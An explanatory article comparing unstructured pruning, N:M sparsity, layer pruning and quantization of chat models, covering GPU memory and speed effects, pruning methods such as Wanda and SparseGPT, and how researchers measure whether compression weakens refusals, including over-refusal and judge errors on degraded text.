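# Unstructured pruning, N:M sparsity, layer pruning and quantization of chat models: speed, accuracy and safety compared

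## How chat models use their weights, and how their safety is measured

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller or faster while keeping as much of its ability as possible. Chat models are the language models behind assistants that answer questions and follow instructions. Engineers commonly compress them in four ways. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, N:M sparsity sets weights to zero in a fixed pattern, layer pruning removes whole layers, and quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Engineers usually compress a model to cut costs. A smaller model fits on a cheaper graphics processor (GPU), sometimes on a laptop or phone, and may answer sooner.

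Chat models refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud, because their developers trained them to. Refusals depend on the same weights that compression alters, so a compressed model may keep its test scores but refuse fewer of these requests. One argument is that removing weights in patterns, or whole layers at a time, weakens refusals more than removing weights one by one. Judging this argument requires knowing what the weights do and how researchers count refusals.

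### Weights, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The weights are numbers that training adjusted to improve these predictions. They are arranged in rectangular grids called matrices, and the model's basic operation is to multiply a list of numbers $x$ by a matrix $W$ to get a new list $y = Wx$. Each entry of $y$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, so setting one weight to zero removes the direct effect of one input on one output. The numbers in $x$ and $y$ are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with every prompt.

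Most current chat models are transformers, stacks of layers that share a design but have their own weights. For each token the model carries along one list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Qwen-2.5-7B, a chat model from Alibaba. This running list is the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes a correction and adds it back, in two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

$$a = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h' = a + \text{MLP}(a)$$

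Here $h$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h'$ is the stream as it leaves. The attention block moves information between tokens, so a pronoun can receive information from the noun it stands for. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block) works on each token separately. It widens the list, to 18,944 numbers in Qwen-2.5-7B, and narrows it again. Because a layer only adds to the stream, an engineer can delete a whole layer and the next one still receives a list of the right length, though it may not be able to use that list well.

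The MLP blocks hold most of the weights in large models, according to *SweetSpot* (2026), a study of energy use. In one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, they account for about 407 of 470 megabytes of memory traffic (Chen, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, 2026). When a method removes the same share of every matrix, most of the weights it removes therefore come from the MLPs.

### Why size costs time

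Eight billion weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each come to 16 gigabytes. Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer chat model from Meta on which researchers have run many compression experiments, has 16.06 GB of weights by Chen's count. (In units of $2^{30}$ bytes the same model measures 14.96, and von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, a comparison of compression methods, print that number as "GB".)

To generate one token, the GPU has to read essentially all of those weights from its memory. It also has to read the stored attention data for the conversation so far, known as the KV cache. That sets a minimum time per token:

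$$t_{\text{floor}} = \frac{W + K}{B}$$

where $W$ is the size of the weights in bytes (a different use of the letter from the matrix above), $K$ the size of the KV cache and $B$ the peak rate at which the GPU can read memory. For Llama-3.1-8B with 2,048 tokens of context, $K$ is only about 0.27 GB. An L4, a modest NVIDIA data-centre card that reads 300 GB per second, therefore needs at least 54 milliseconds per token. An H100, at 3,350 GB per second, needs at least 5.

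Real systems fall short of this limit, especially fast ones. Chen measured Llama-3.1-8B at 78% of the ideal speed on the L4 and 30% on the H100, which works out at roughly 70 and 16 milliseconds per token. The H100 has eleven times the L4's memory speed but generated tokens only a little over four times as fast. Chen attributes the shortfall to the time the host processor spends launching the many small operations in each layer. To test this, he recorded the launches once and replayed them together, which sped up Qwen-2.5-7B by a factor of 1.26 on the H100 and 1.03 on the L4. The larger gain on the H100 fits his explanation, but a factor of 1.26 closes only a small part of a more than threefold gap, so other overheads probably contribute. Compression that halves the bytes the software actually reads may therefore not halve the generation time.

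The model can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so with a 1,000-token prompt the GPU uses each weight it fetches for 1,000 tokens. During generation for a single user, it uses each fetched weight for only one token. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so this kind of generation performs about one arithmetic operation per byte read. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of one to two for single-token generation, far too few to keep the arithmetic units busy. Generation is then memory-bound (limited by memory traffic), while prompt processing is usually compute-bound (limited by the speed of arithmetic). *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025) describes the same difference for single users on Apple's chips.

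The split has exceptions. A server that answers many users at once can use each weight it fetches for all of them. In simulations for *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised chips, generation moved towards being compute-bound at large batch sizes, while prompts as short as 64 tokens became sensitive to memory speed. A claim that a method makes a model "twice as fast" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the workload. Von Rad and colleagues timed their models on 1,024 tokens of input and 16 of output, which is mostly prompt processing. For long answers, generation often takes most of the time because the model produces tokens one after another.

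### From base model to compressed chat model

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. A base model may well respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them. Developers then train it further on examples of requests and good answers, which is called instruction tuning. Preference training usually follows, in which people or other models compare answers and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred ones more likely. Safety training uses the same methods on harmful requests, with a refusal as the preferred answer.

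In a small experiment reported in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) gave safety training to models that run one block of layers several times. The training data consisted of 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 worked maths problems. They included the maths because without it every target answer was a line or two long, and the models learned to answer everything in one line. Safety training can easily change behaviour unrelated to safety, such as the length of answers.

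Normally, someone downloads a finished chat model, compresses it and puts it to use, often without further training. Von Rad and colleagues note that safety training often cannot be repeated when the model has to run on a device or handle private data. The person compressing the model may also lack the developer's safety data and the hardware for training. Without more safety training, the compressed model has only the refusal behaviour that survived compression.

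The abilities a compressed model keeps depend partly on calibration data, the sample of text that many compression methods use to decide which weights to remove or how to round them. The engineer runs the sample through the dense (uncompressed) model and records the activations. A pruning method can then estimate how much each weight matters to the output on that text, and a quantization method can look for the rounding that degrades the output least. For the two pruning methods that von Rad and colleagues tested, the default sample is C4, a large collection of web pages. With C4, a Llama-3.1-8B with half its weights pruned scored 36.9% on grade-school maths problems. It scored 55% when they calibrated on maths and science questions instead, against 76.8% for the dense model. C4 presumably contains few harmful requests followed by refusals, so calibrating on it would give little evidence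 about weights that matter only for refusing. How much this weakens refusals in practice is an empirical question.

### Counting refusals

The simplest safety measure is the refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. Developers want it to be high for harmful prompts. Researchers take these prompts from public collections such as AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and may add a jailbreak, wording meant to get a safety-trained model to answer anyway. The attack success rate is the share of these attempts that work.

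Researchers differ on what counts as "working". Some count any answer without a refusal as a success, while others count only harmful compliance, where the model gives real, usable help. In the tests of Azizi and colleagues, the intact Qwen3-1.7B, another small Alibaba model, refused 80.3% of harmful prompts, gave real help on 8.9%, and did neither on the rest. Counting non-refusals would put the failure rate at 19.7%, more than double the rate of actual help. Souly and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that many answers without a refusal contain nothing useful.

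A model can also get a high refusal rate on harmful prompts by refusing everything. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and the standard test for it is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), which uses safe prompts that contain alarming words. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example "kill a process", a programmer's term for stopping a program. A newer test in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 580 similar prompts, some safe and some unsafe for comparison, and adds conversations of several turns. Over-refusal depends on the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) as well as the weights. In *XSTest*, a Mistral model fully refused only two of the safe prompts, but with a safety-minded system prompt it fully refused 9.6% and partly refused another 9.2%. A fair test of compression therefore has to use the same system prompt before and after.

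The refusal gap combines the two sides:

$$\text{gap} = \text{refusal rate on harmful prompts} - \text{refusal rate on harmless prompts}$$

A model that refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 harmless ones has a gap of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A model that refuses every prompt has a gap of 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that refuses none also has a gap of 0. With only 100 prompts of each kind, the margin of error on the 0.85 is about ±0.07, so a compressed version with a gap of 0.80 is not clearly worse.

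The gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests doesn't show how high either rate is. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones is overly cautious, but it has the same gap (0.45) as a model that refuses only 50% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Reports of the gap should therefore include both refusal rates, and preferably harmful compliance as well.

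### When the text is broken

Researchers usually use a judge to label thousands of answers, rather than reading them all themselves. The judge is usually another language model, trained to label each answer as harmful, harmless or a refusal. Judges work fairly well on fluent text, but a badly compressed model may not write fluently, and the judge can then label harmless answers as harmful or harmful answers as harmless.

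Azizi and colleagues give an example of broken text that looks unsafe. When asked how to get around plagiarism detectors, a looped model running at a quarter of its normal depth wrote about "the use of bypassing bypasses" and then repeated ".com" well over a hundred times. The judge labelled the answer harmful compliance because it stayed on topic and contained no refusal, although it was useless. To catch such cases, the team dropped an answer before scoring if more than 25% of its three-word sequences had appeared earlier in the answer, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. They chose these thresholds at full depth, where the filter kept at least 92% of the answers.

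Filtering may leave few, unrepresentative answers, and it can raise measured harm as well as lower it. Another of the looped models, run at two loops instead of 32, showed harmful compliance of 0.381 before filtering and 0.905 after, because only 42 of 260 answers remained. Reports of filtered scores should therefore include the share of answers kept.

Broken text can look safe too, and here the filter may not help. When Azizi and colleagues cut Qwen3-1.7B down to 7 of its 28 layers, it wrote long strings of non-words. In the sample they print, nothing repeats, so the text passes the filter, and the judge called it a refusal. About four fifths of this model's answers to harmful prompts got through. The refusal rate on harmful prompts actually rose, and only the harmless prompts gave the game away:

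| Model | Refusal rate, harmful prompts | Refusal rate, harmless prompts | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example above | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Refuses everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, all 28 layers | 0.803 | 0.053 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 28 layers | 0.953 | 0.994 | −0.041 |

An ordinary ability test exposes the same failure: the cut-down model solved none of 120 grade-school maths problems, where the intact one solved 73%.

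Judges also misclassify text that is merely unusual. Von Rad and colleagues checked one of their judges, a small harmful-response classifier, against human labels. It matched them on 91 of 100 answers overall but on only 8 of 13 answers to jailbreak prompts, where unusual formats, such as letters replaced by digits, caused errors in both directions. Thirteen answers are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but enough to cast doubt on exact jailbreak scores. Von Rad and colleagues argue that comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores because the same judge scored every model. That holds only if the models write in similar ways, and compression can change how a model writes. When Azizi and colleagues scored the same answers with two judges from one family, the scores differed most at the shallowest setting, where the text was most degraded. In the worst case,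 harmful compliance was 0.62 according to one judge and 0.47 according to the other.

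## Unstructured pruning: removing individual weights

Unstructured pruning can set any weight in a matrix to zero. The engineer chooses a sparsity (the share of weights to remove), scores every weight and zeroes the lowest-scoring ones. Engineers usually prune the matrices inside the transformer layers but not the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* that the pruned matrices hold around 99% of a large model's weights.

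The aim is to change each matrix's output as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert WX - \hat W X \rVert^2$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix and $\hat W$ the pruned one. $X$ holds the activations that entered $W$ while the model read the calibration data, with one row per input and one column per token. A large matrix has too many possible sets of zeros to try them all. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) note in *SparseGPT* that choosing the zeros together with the best values for the surviving weights is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient exact method. Engineers therefore use approximate methods. Magnitude pruning ignores $X$, Wanda uses the size of each input, and SparseGPT also uses the correlations between inputs.

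### Magnitude and Wanda

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute value:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|$$

Row $i$ stands for an output and column $j$ for an input. The method needs no calibration data, and its only significant computation is sorting the weights. It works well on many smaller networks but badly on large language models, whose layer inputs differ greatly in size. Sun and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Dettmers and colleagues that, in models above about 6 billion parameters, a few activations are about 100 times larger than typical ones. A tiny weight on such an input can affect the output more than a large weight on an ordinary input.

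Sun and colleagues designed Wanda (short for "weights and activations") to take this into account. It multiplies the size of the weight by the norm of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

The norm $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of input $j$'s squared values over all calibration tokens. Wanda compares scores only within a row, so at 50% sparsity every output loses half of its incoming weights.

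A row of eight weights shows the difference. Every input has a norm of 1 except the sixth, which has a norm of 4.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Input norm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Magnitude score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Wanda score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
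| Magnitude, 50% | keep | keep | keep | keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanda, 50% | keep | keep | keep | 0 | 0 | keep | 0 | 0 |

The −0.2 has the second-highest Wanda score because its input is so large, and it survives in place of the 0.5. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared output error is simply the sum of the squared Wanda scores of the removed weights. For Wanda's choice that is

$$0.5^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.3525.$$

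For magnitude pruning it is $0.1^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.7425$, more than twice as much.

Wanda also did better when it compared weights within each row instead of across the whole matrix. Sun and colleagues tested both methods on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 7 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose between seven equally likely tokens. The dense model's perplexity was 5.68. Wanda's was 7.26 with the within-row comparison and 7.95 with the whole-matrix one.

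The pruned model's perplexity was 17.29 when magnitude pruning compared weights across the whole matrix and 8.86 when it compared them within each column. All the weights in a column share one input, so the size of that input can't change their ranking, and Wanda removes exactly the same weights as magnitude pruning. Much of the damage from magnitude pruning therefore seems to come from comparing weights whose inputs differ in size.

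### SparseGPT

SparseGPT removes weights and adjusts the surviving ones to make up for the loss. It starts from the matrix $H = XX^\top$, whose entries measure how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. (In practice it adds a small constant to the diagonal so that the inverse is stable.) For each weight $w_m$ in a row, it computes

$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}, \qquad \delta_m = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\, H^{-1}_{:,m}$$

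The score $\varepsilon_m$ is the squared error that remains after the best adjustment, and $\delta_m$ gives the change to each weight in the row. If the inputs are uncorrelated, $H$ is diagonal, so $\varepsilon_m$ is the square of the Wanda score and $\delta_m$ changes only the weight being removed. SparseGPT would then treat the row above exactly as Wanda does.

Now suppose inputs 4 and 6 have a correlation of 0.8. Input 6 is four times as large as input 4, so the best estimate of input 4 is 0.8/4 = 0.2 times input 6. When SparseGPT removes the weight of 0.5 on input 4, it adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the weight on input 6, which goes from −0.2 to −0.1. The error from removing the weight on input 4 falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the row's total error falls from 0.3525 to 0.1925. Wanda keeps the same four weights but doesn't change their values, so its error stays at 0.3525.

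Doing this exactly for a whole matrix would be very slow, because each row loses different weights and would need its own matrix inverse. Frantar and Alistarh instead work through the columns from left to right and adjust only the weights to the right of the current column, so all rows can share the same sequence of inverses. In the first half of OPT-2.7B, an older Meta model, this shortcut gave output errors about 20% larger on average than exact adjustment with the same zeros. SparseGPT chooses the zeros for 128 columns at a time, so some columns can lose more weights than others.

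### Cost and quality of the three methods

For a matrix with $d$ inputs and about as many outputs, the computation needed for Wanda's scores grows with $d^2$, in proportion to the number of weights, while SparseGPT's grows with $d^3$. Sun and colleagues timed the scoring step on A6000 GPUs. Wanda took 0.54 seconds on LLaMA-7B and 5.6 seconds on LLaMA-65B, while SparseGPT took 203 seconds and about 23 minutes. These times exclude the one pass of calibration text through the model that both methods also need. Frantar and Alistarh used SparseGPT to prune models of 175 billion parameters in about four hours on a single A100 GPU. An engineer needs to prune a model only once, so saving three minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model is a weak reason to prefer Wanda.

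Wanda does need less calibration data. Both methods normally use 128 passages from C4, a collection of web pages, but with a single passage Wanda still reached a perplexity of 7.66 on LLaMA-7B, against 7.26 with all 128.

At 50% sparsity, adjusting the surviving weights made almost no difference in these tests. On LLaMA-7B, SparseGPT had a perplexity of 7.22 and Wanda had 7.26, and adding SparseGPT-style adjustments to Wanda did not lower its perplexity. At 70% sparsity, the adjustments cut Wanda's perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7, which is still far too high for a useful model.

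More demanding tests may separate the methods even at 50%. In *SpenseGPT*, Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) removed two of every four neighbouring weights in the MLP blocks of Qwen3-32B, a recent Alibaba model. The average score on four tests of reasoning, coding and following instructions fell from 71.7 to 60.3 with SparseGPT and to 19.0 with Wanda. This fixed pattern damages a model more than removing weights anywhere, so the gap may be smaller with unstructured pruning. The result is still a reason to doubt that the two methods are interchangeable, since the earlier evidence came from perplexity and easier tests.

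Both do much better than magnitude pruning. On OPT-175B, magnitude pruning caused significant losses beyond 10% sparsity and a complete collapse beyond 30%, while SparseGPT reached 60% with little increase in perplexity. Frantar and Alistarh also found that larger models generally tolerate pruning better.

The damage varies a good deal among newer chat models. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) pruned Mistral-7B-Instruct to 50% sparsity, which raised perplexity from 4.37 to 4.52 with Wanda and to 6.29 with magnitude pruning. Removing weights at random raised it to nearly 98,000. On the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, Wanda raised perplexity from 4.44 to 5.66 and magnitude pruning raised it to 37.45.

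A pruned model can have low perplexity and still behave differently from the original. In the same experiment, the Wanda-pruned Mistral chose the stereotyped answer to 52% of questions that the given text did not answer, up from 28% before pruning. The other two models, Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-9b, showed almost no change at 50% sparsity, but all three became more biased at 70%.

Without further training, the practical limit for pruning models of around 7 billion parameters is about 50 to 60% of the weights. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Llama has a perplexity of 5.5 when dense and, when pruned with Wanda, 7.8 at 50% sparsity, 15.3 at 60% and 215 at 70%. Hardware therefore has to gain speed from matrices that are only about half zeros.

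### Why scattered zeros rarely speed up a GPU

Setting a weight to zero does not remove it from the file. An ordinary dense multiplication still reads the zero from memory as a 16-bit number and multiplies by it. Rath and Maliakkal stored and ran their pruned models this way on Apple computers and found that they took up no less storage and ran no faster.

To save memory, software has to store only the surviving weights, and then it also has to store their positions. After Wanda, the row above keeps 0.9, −0.7, 0.6 and −0.2, which take 4 × 16 = 64 bits. The dense row takes 128. There are several ways to record the positions:

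- A list of positions (1, 2, 3, 6) at 16 bits each adds 64 bits. The row takes 128 bits again, so the format saves nothing.
- A bitmap uses one bit per original weight, 1 for "kept" and 0 for "removed". Here it is 11100100, which adds 8 bits. The row takes 72 bits, or 9 per original weight.
- A list of gaps records the distance from each surviving weight to the one before it (1, 1, 1, 3). At 4 bits each, the gaps add 16 bits. The row takes 80 bits, or 10 per original weight.

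Macko and Boža (2025), in *MACKO*, a format of the gap type, give general formulas for these costs. If $d$ is now the share of weights kept, the position list needs $32d$ bits per original weight, the bitmap $16d + 1$ and the gap list about $20d$. (If a gap is longer than 16, their format stores an extra zero to bridge it, but at these sparsities that is rare.)

| Format | 30% sparsity | 50% sparsity | 70% sparsity |
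|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| List of positions | 22.4 | 16 | 9.6 |
| Bitmap | 12.2 | 9 | 5.8 |
| List of gaps | 14 | 10 | 6 |

*Bits per original weight.*

So removing half the weights saves at most about 44% of the memory with these formats, while storing every weight in 8 bits saves 50%.

Recording which weights remain takes a larger share of memory when each weight is stored in fewer bits. With 4-bit weights and 50% sparsity, a bitmap adds one bit per original weight, for a total of 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 bits, so removing half the weights saves only a quarter of the memory. Combining pruning with quantization can still be worthwhile. On OPT-175B, Frantar and Alistarh measured a lower perplexity for this combination (8.29) than for 3-bit quantization without pruning (8.68), which takes the same space.

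The GPU also has to be able to compute with the compact format. Modern NVIDIA GPUs do most of their matrix arithmetic on tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. These circuits can skip zeros directly only when the zeros follow a fixed pattern of two in every four weights. The GPU's general-purpose cores can handle irregular patterns, but they are much slower at matrix multiplication.

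*Flash-LLM* (2023) introduced a kernel (the program that the GPU runs for the multiplication) that reads the compressed weights from memory, restores the zeros in fast on-chip storage and then does an ordinary dense multiplication. This saves no arithmetic, but it can still speed up generation for a few users, which is memory-bound. With a 9-bit format, the GPU reads 9/16 as many bytes for the weights, so the multiplication can be at most 16/9, or about 1.8, times as fast. Prompt processing is usually compute-bound, so the extra work of unpacking can slow it down.

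### What specialised GPU kernels achieve

Older sparse kernels were of little use for pruned language models because developers designed them for matrices with far more zeros. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, describes most methods for multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector as suited to matrices with about 99% zeros, which are common in scientific computing.

MACKO targets language models running for one user on consumer graphics cards. On three NVIDIA cards, its matrix multiplications matched dense ones at sparsities as low as 20%, and consistently at 30%. Macko and Boža then pruned Llama-2-7B with Wanda and generated 100 tokens from an empty prompt on an RTX 4090:

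| Sparsity | Size (GB) | Tokens per second | Speedup over dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 13.59 | 66.5 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 13.77 | 66.4 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 12.08 | 73.9 | 1.11 |
| 40% | 10.53 | 85.5 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 8.87 | 98.6 | 1.48 |
| 60% | 7.14 | 119.3 | 1.79 |
| 70% | 5.61 | 150.8 | 2.27 |

At 50% sparsity the model was 1.53 times smaller and 1.48 times faster, so the speedup nearly matched the memory saving. An empty prompt is a favourable test, since there is no prompt to process and very little stored attention data. The benefit is also small at low sparsity. Even MACKO gains at most 11% when 10 to 30% of the weights are pruned, the range used in some jailbreak experiments.

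Data-centre GPUs are harder to speed up this way. Lu and colleagues, who worked with the H100, begin their paper by claiming that no existing sparse kernel beats dense multiplication at around 50% sparsity. Macko and Boža had already done so on consumer cards, but Lu and colleagues did not test MACKO. The two results can both be right because the workloads and hardware differ. Lu and colleagues multiplied for batches of 16 or 32 users at once, while MACKO handles one. The H100's memory is also more than three times as fast as the RTX 4090's, which leaves less time to unpack positions while the next weights arrive.

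The kernel by Lu and colleagues rearranges irregularly pruned weights to fit the tensor cores, which accept at most two non-zero weights in each group of four. In the example row, the first group has three non-zero weights and the second has one, so the kernel stores the extra weight, 0.6, in the free slot in the second group, along with a short code for where it belongs. At 50% sparsity, about 17.7% of the remaining weights have to be moved this way, and fewer than 1% fit in no group and go into an ordinary position list.

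Lu and colleagues report that this is the first kernel to beat dense multiplication on GPUs with such fast memory. Most of their speedups are relative to other sparse kernels. For example, OPT-30B with a batch of 16 ran 26% faster overall than with SpInfer, a kernel from 2025 that uses a bitmap. Peak memory was 21% lower than with the dense model, about half the reduction expected from the size of the weights, probably because peak memory also includes the attention data for 16 conversations. The kernel was slower than dense multiplication for large batches and prompt processing.

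Results on the A10G, a mid-range data-centre card, support the idea that the hardware matters. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a kernel that skips pruned weights and, as the model runs, small activations. On average, it multiplied matrices 1.88 times as fast as dense code and 1.24 times as fast as SpInfer, which skips only weights. Those averages suggest that SpInfer was roughly 1.5 times as fast as dense code on this card. The 1.88-fold speedup can't be credited to weight pruning alone, and it covers only the matrix multiplications, not the whole model.

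Unstructured pruning is still not an easy way to gain speed. *Celty* (2026), another proposal for skipping both weights and activations, describes the gains from weight pruning at moderate sparsity as modest. An engineer also has to find a kernel that suits the GPU, batch size and sparsity, whereas deleting whole layers speeds up ordinary dense code.

### CPUs and other hardware

CPUs have slower memory than GPUs and handle irregular data more easily, so unstructured pruning suits them better. In 2023 Frantar and Alistarh ran a pruned OPT-2.7B on an 18-core Intel processor with DeepSparse, a commercial inference program. With a batch of 400 tokens, the pruned model ran 1.57 times as fast as the dense one at 40% sparsity, 1.82 times at 50% and 2.16 times at 60%. These gains are close to the limit, since skipping half of the work at 50% sparsity could at best double the speed. *Leave it to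 the Specialist* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B ran about 4 times as fast in DeepSparse at 90% sparsity, but a model of this size would need substantial further training to remain useful with so few weights.

Newer Intel server processors contain matrix units called AMX. In *SparAMX*, AbouElhamayed, Dotzel and colleagues (2025) store the weights with a bitmap and rebuild each small block just before the matrix unit uses it. When they profiled layers sized like those in Llama-3-8B, the share of processor capacity lost to waiting for main memory fell from 87.5% with dense weights to 5.7% with sparse ones. Whole-model generation was up to 1.42 times as fast as with PyTorch, the standard software. Some of that gain may come from better code rather than from sparsity, because the comparison changes both.

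Chips designed for irregular zeros avoid many of these problems. *Leave it to the Specialist* mentions Cerebras, whose processors support unstructured sparsity directly. But few people who download a chat model have access to such a machine. Most of them rent NVIDIA GPUs, whose tensor cores can skip zeros only if they follow a fixed pattern.

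## N:M sparsity: removing weights in a fixed pattern

With N:M sparsity, the engineer gives up some freedom over which weights to remove so that a GPU can skip the zeros. Each row of a matrix splits into groups of M neighbouring weights, and at most N weights in each group may stay non-zero:

$$\lVert W_{i,g} \rVert_0 \le N$$

Here $W_{i,g}$ is group $g$ of row $i$, and the double bars with the small 0 count its non-zero weights. A row holds the weights for one output, so a group covers M neighbouring inputs. At least two weights in each group of four are zero in a 2:4 matrix, and at least four in each group of eight are zero in a 4:8 matrix. Both patterns remove half the weights.

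Papers differ on what N counts. *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (2022) uses N for the number of weights kept in each group, while *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the number of zeros. The two definitions are equivalent for 2:4 and 4:8, where half of each group is kept, but a 6:8 matrix has lost a quarter of its weights under the first definition and three quarters under the second.

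### What the pattern costs

Neighbouring inputs usually have no special connection, since their order is an accident of training. A group can therefore contain four important weights or none, and 2:4 keeps two either way. The eight-weight row from the discussion of Wanda shows the effect:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
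| Wanda score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Unstructured, 50% | keep | keep | keep | 0 | 0 | keep | 0 | 0 |
| 2:4 | keep | keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | keep | 0 | keep |

The first four weights all score at least 0.5, but two of them have to go, so the row loses 0.6 and 0.5. The other group keeps 0.3, which unstructured pruning would have removed. With uncorrelated inputs, the squared output error is

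$$0.6^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.6225,$$

compared with 0.3525 for unstructured pruning. The difference of 0.27 comes entirely from losing 0.6 and keeping 0.3.

SparseGPT's adjustments also reduce the error with 2:4 sparsity. If inputs 4 and 6 again have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting the remaining weight on input 6 can partly make up for removing the weight on input 4, and the error falls from 0.6225 to 0.4625. Unstructured SparseGPT had an error of 0.1925 on this row, so the 2:4 pattern still adds 0.27.

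A fixed pattern reduces the number of possible masks (choices of which weights to keep). There are 70 ways to keep four of the row's eight weights. The 2:4 pattern allows only six choices in each group of four, which leaves 6 × 6 = 36 masks for the row. A 4:8 pattern allows all 70, so it would prune this row exactly as unstructured pruning does. If half of 16 weights are kept, there are 12,870 possible masks with no pattern, 4,900 with 4:8 and 1,296 with 2:4. Every 2:4 mask also satisfies 4:8, because two groups with two kept weights each make one group with four, but many 4:8 masks do not satisfy 2:4.

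Suppose unstructured pruning removes half the weights in a large matrix and the survivors are scattered at random. About 31% of groups of four then have more than two survivors. Imposing 2:4 would remove about 19% of the weights that unstructured pruning keeps and replace them with lower-scoring weights from other groups. Imposing 4:8 would remove about 14%. Real matrices seem to behave similarly. The H100 kernel by Lu and colleagues had to relocate about 18% of the surviving weights to fit them into 2:4 groups.

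Reordering the inputs can reduce the damage. Swapping positions 3 and 8 in the example row puts two of the four highest scores in each group. The 2:4 mask then keeps the same weights as unstructured pruning, with the same error of 0.3525. But all rows of a matrix share one input order, so an order that helps one output may harm another. The engineer also has to reorder the preceding matrix to match, but this adds no work when the model runs.

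Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues used such reorderings on small image classifiers in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021). MobileNet v2, for example, scored 71.6% before pruning, 69.6% after ordinary 2:4 pruning and retraining, and 71.6% when they reordered the weights first. Most of the larger networks they tested recovered their accuracy without reordering.

### How sparse tensor cores use the pattern

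The same paper, by a team at NVIDIA, describes the hardware for which the company introduced the 2:4 pattern. Sparse tensor cores first appeared in its Ampere generation of GPUs, which includes the A100. Software stores the two surviving values from each group, along with a two-bit code for each value's position, numbered 0 to 3. The example row becomes:

- 0.9 and −0.7, at positions 0 and 1 in the first group
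- −0.2 and 0.3, at positions 1 and 3 in the second group

At 16 bits per weight, a group takes 2 × 16 + 2 × 2 = 36 bits, compared with 64 for a dense group. The row therefore needs 72 bits with 2:4 sparsity, the same as with unstructured pruning and a bitmap.

The advantage of this pattern is that every group takes up the same space. If a group has three zeros, the format still stores two values, one of which is zero. A GPU can therefore calculate where any weight is stored instead of looking it up, and it can read the weights in large, even blocks.

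During the multiplication, the tensor core uses the position codes to pick two of each group's four inputs, and it skips the other two. The output of the example row takes four multiplications instead of eight:

$$y = 0.9x_1 - 0.7x_2 - 0.2x_6 + 0.3x_8$$

Using 2:4 weights instead of dense ones doubles an A100's theoretical arithmetic rate, from 312 trillion to 624 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and from 624 trillion to 1,248 trillion for 8-bit integers. The 2:4 figures include the operations the GPU skips.

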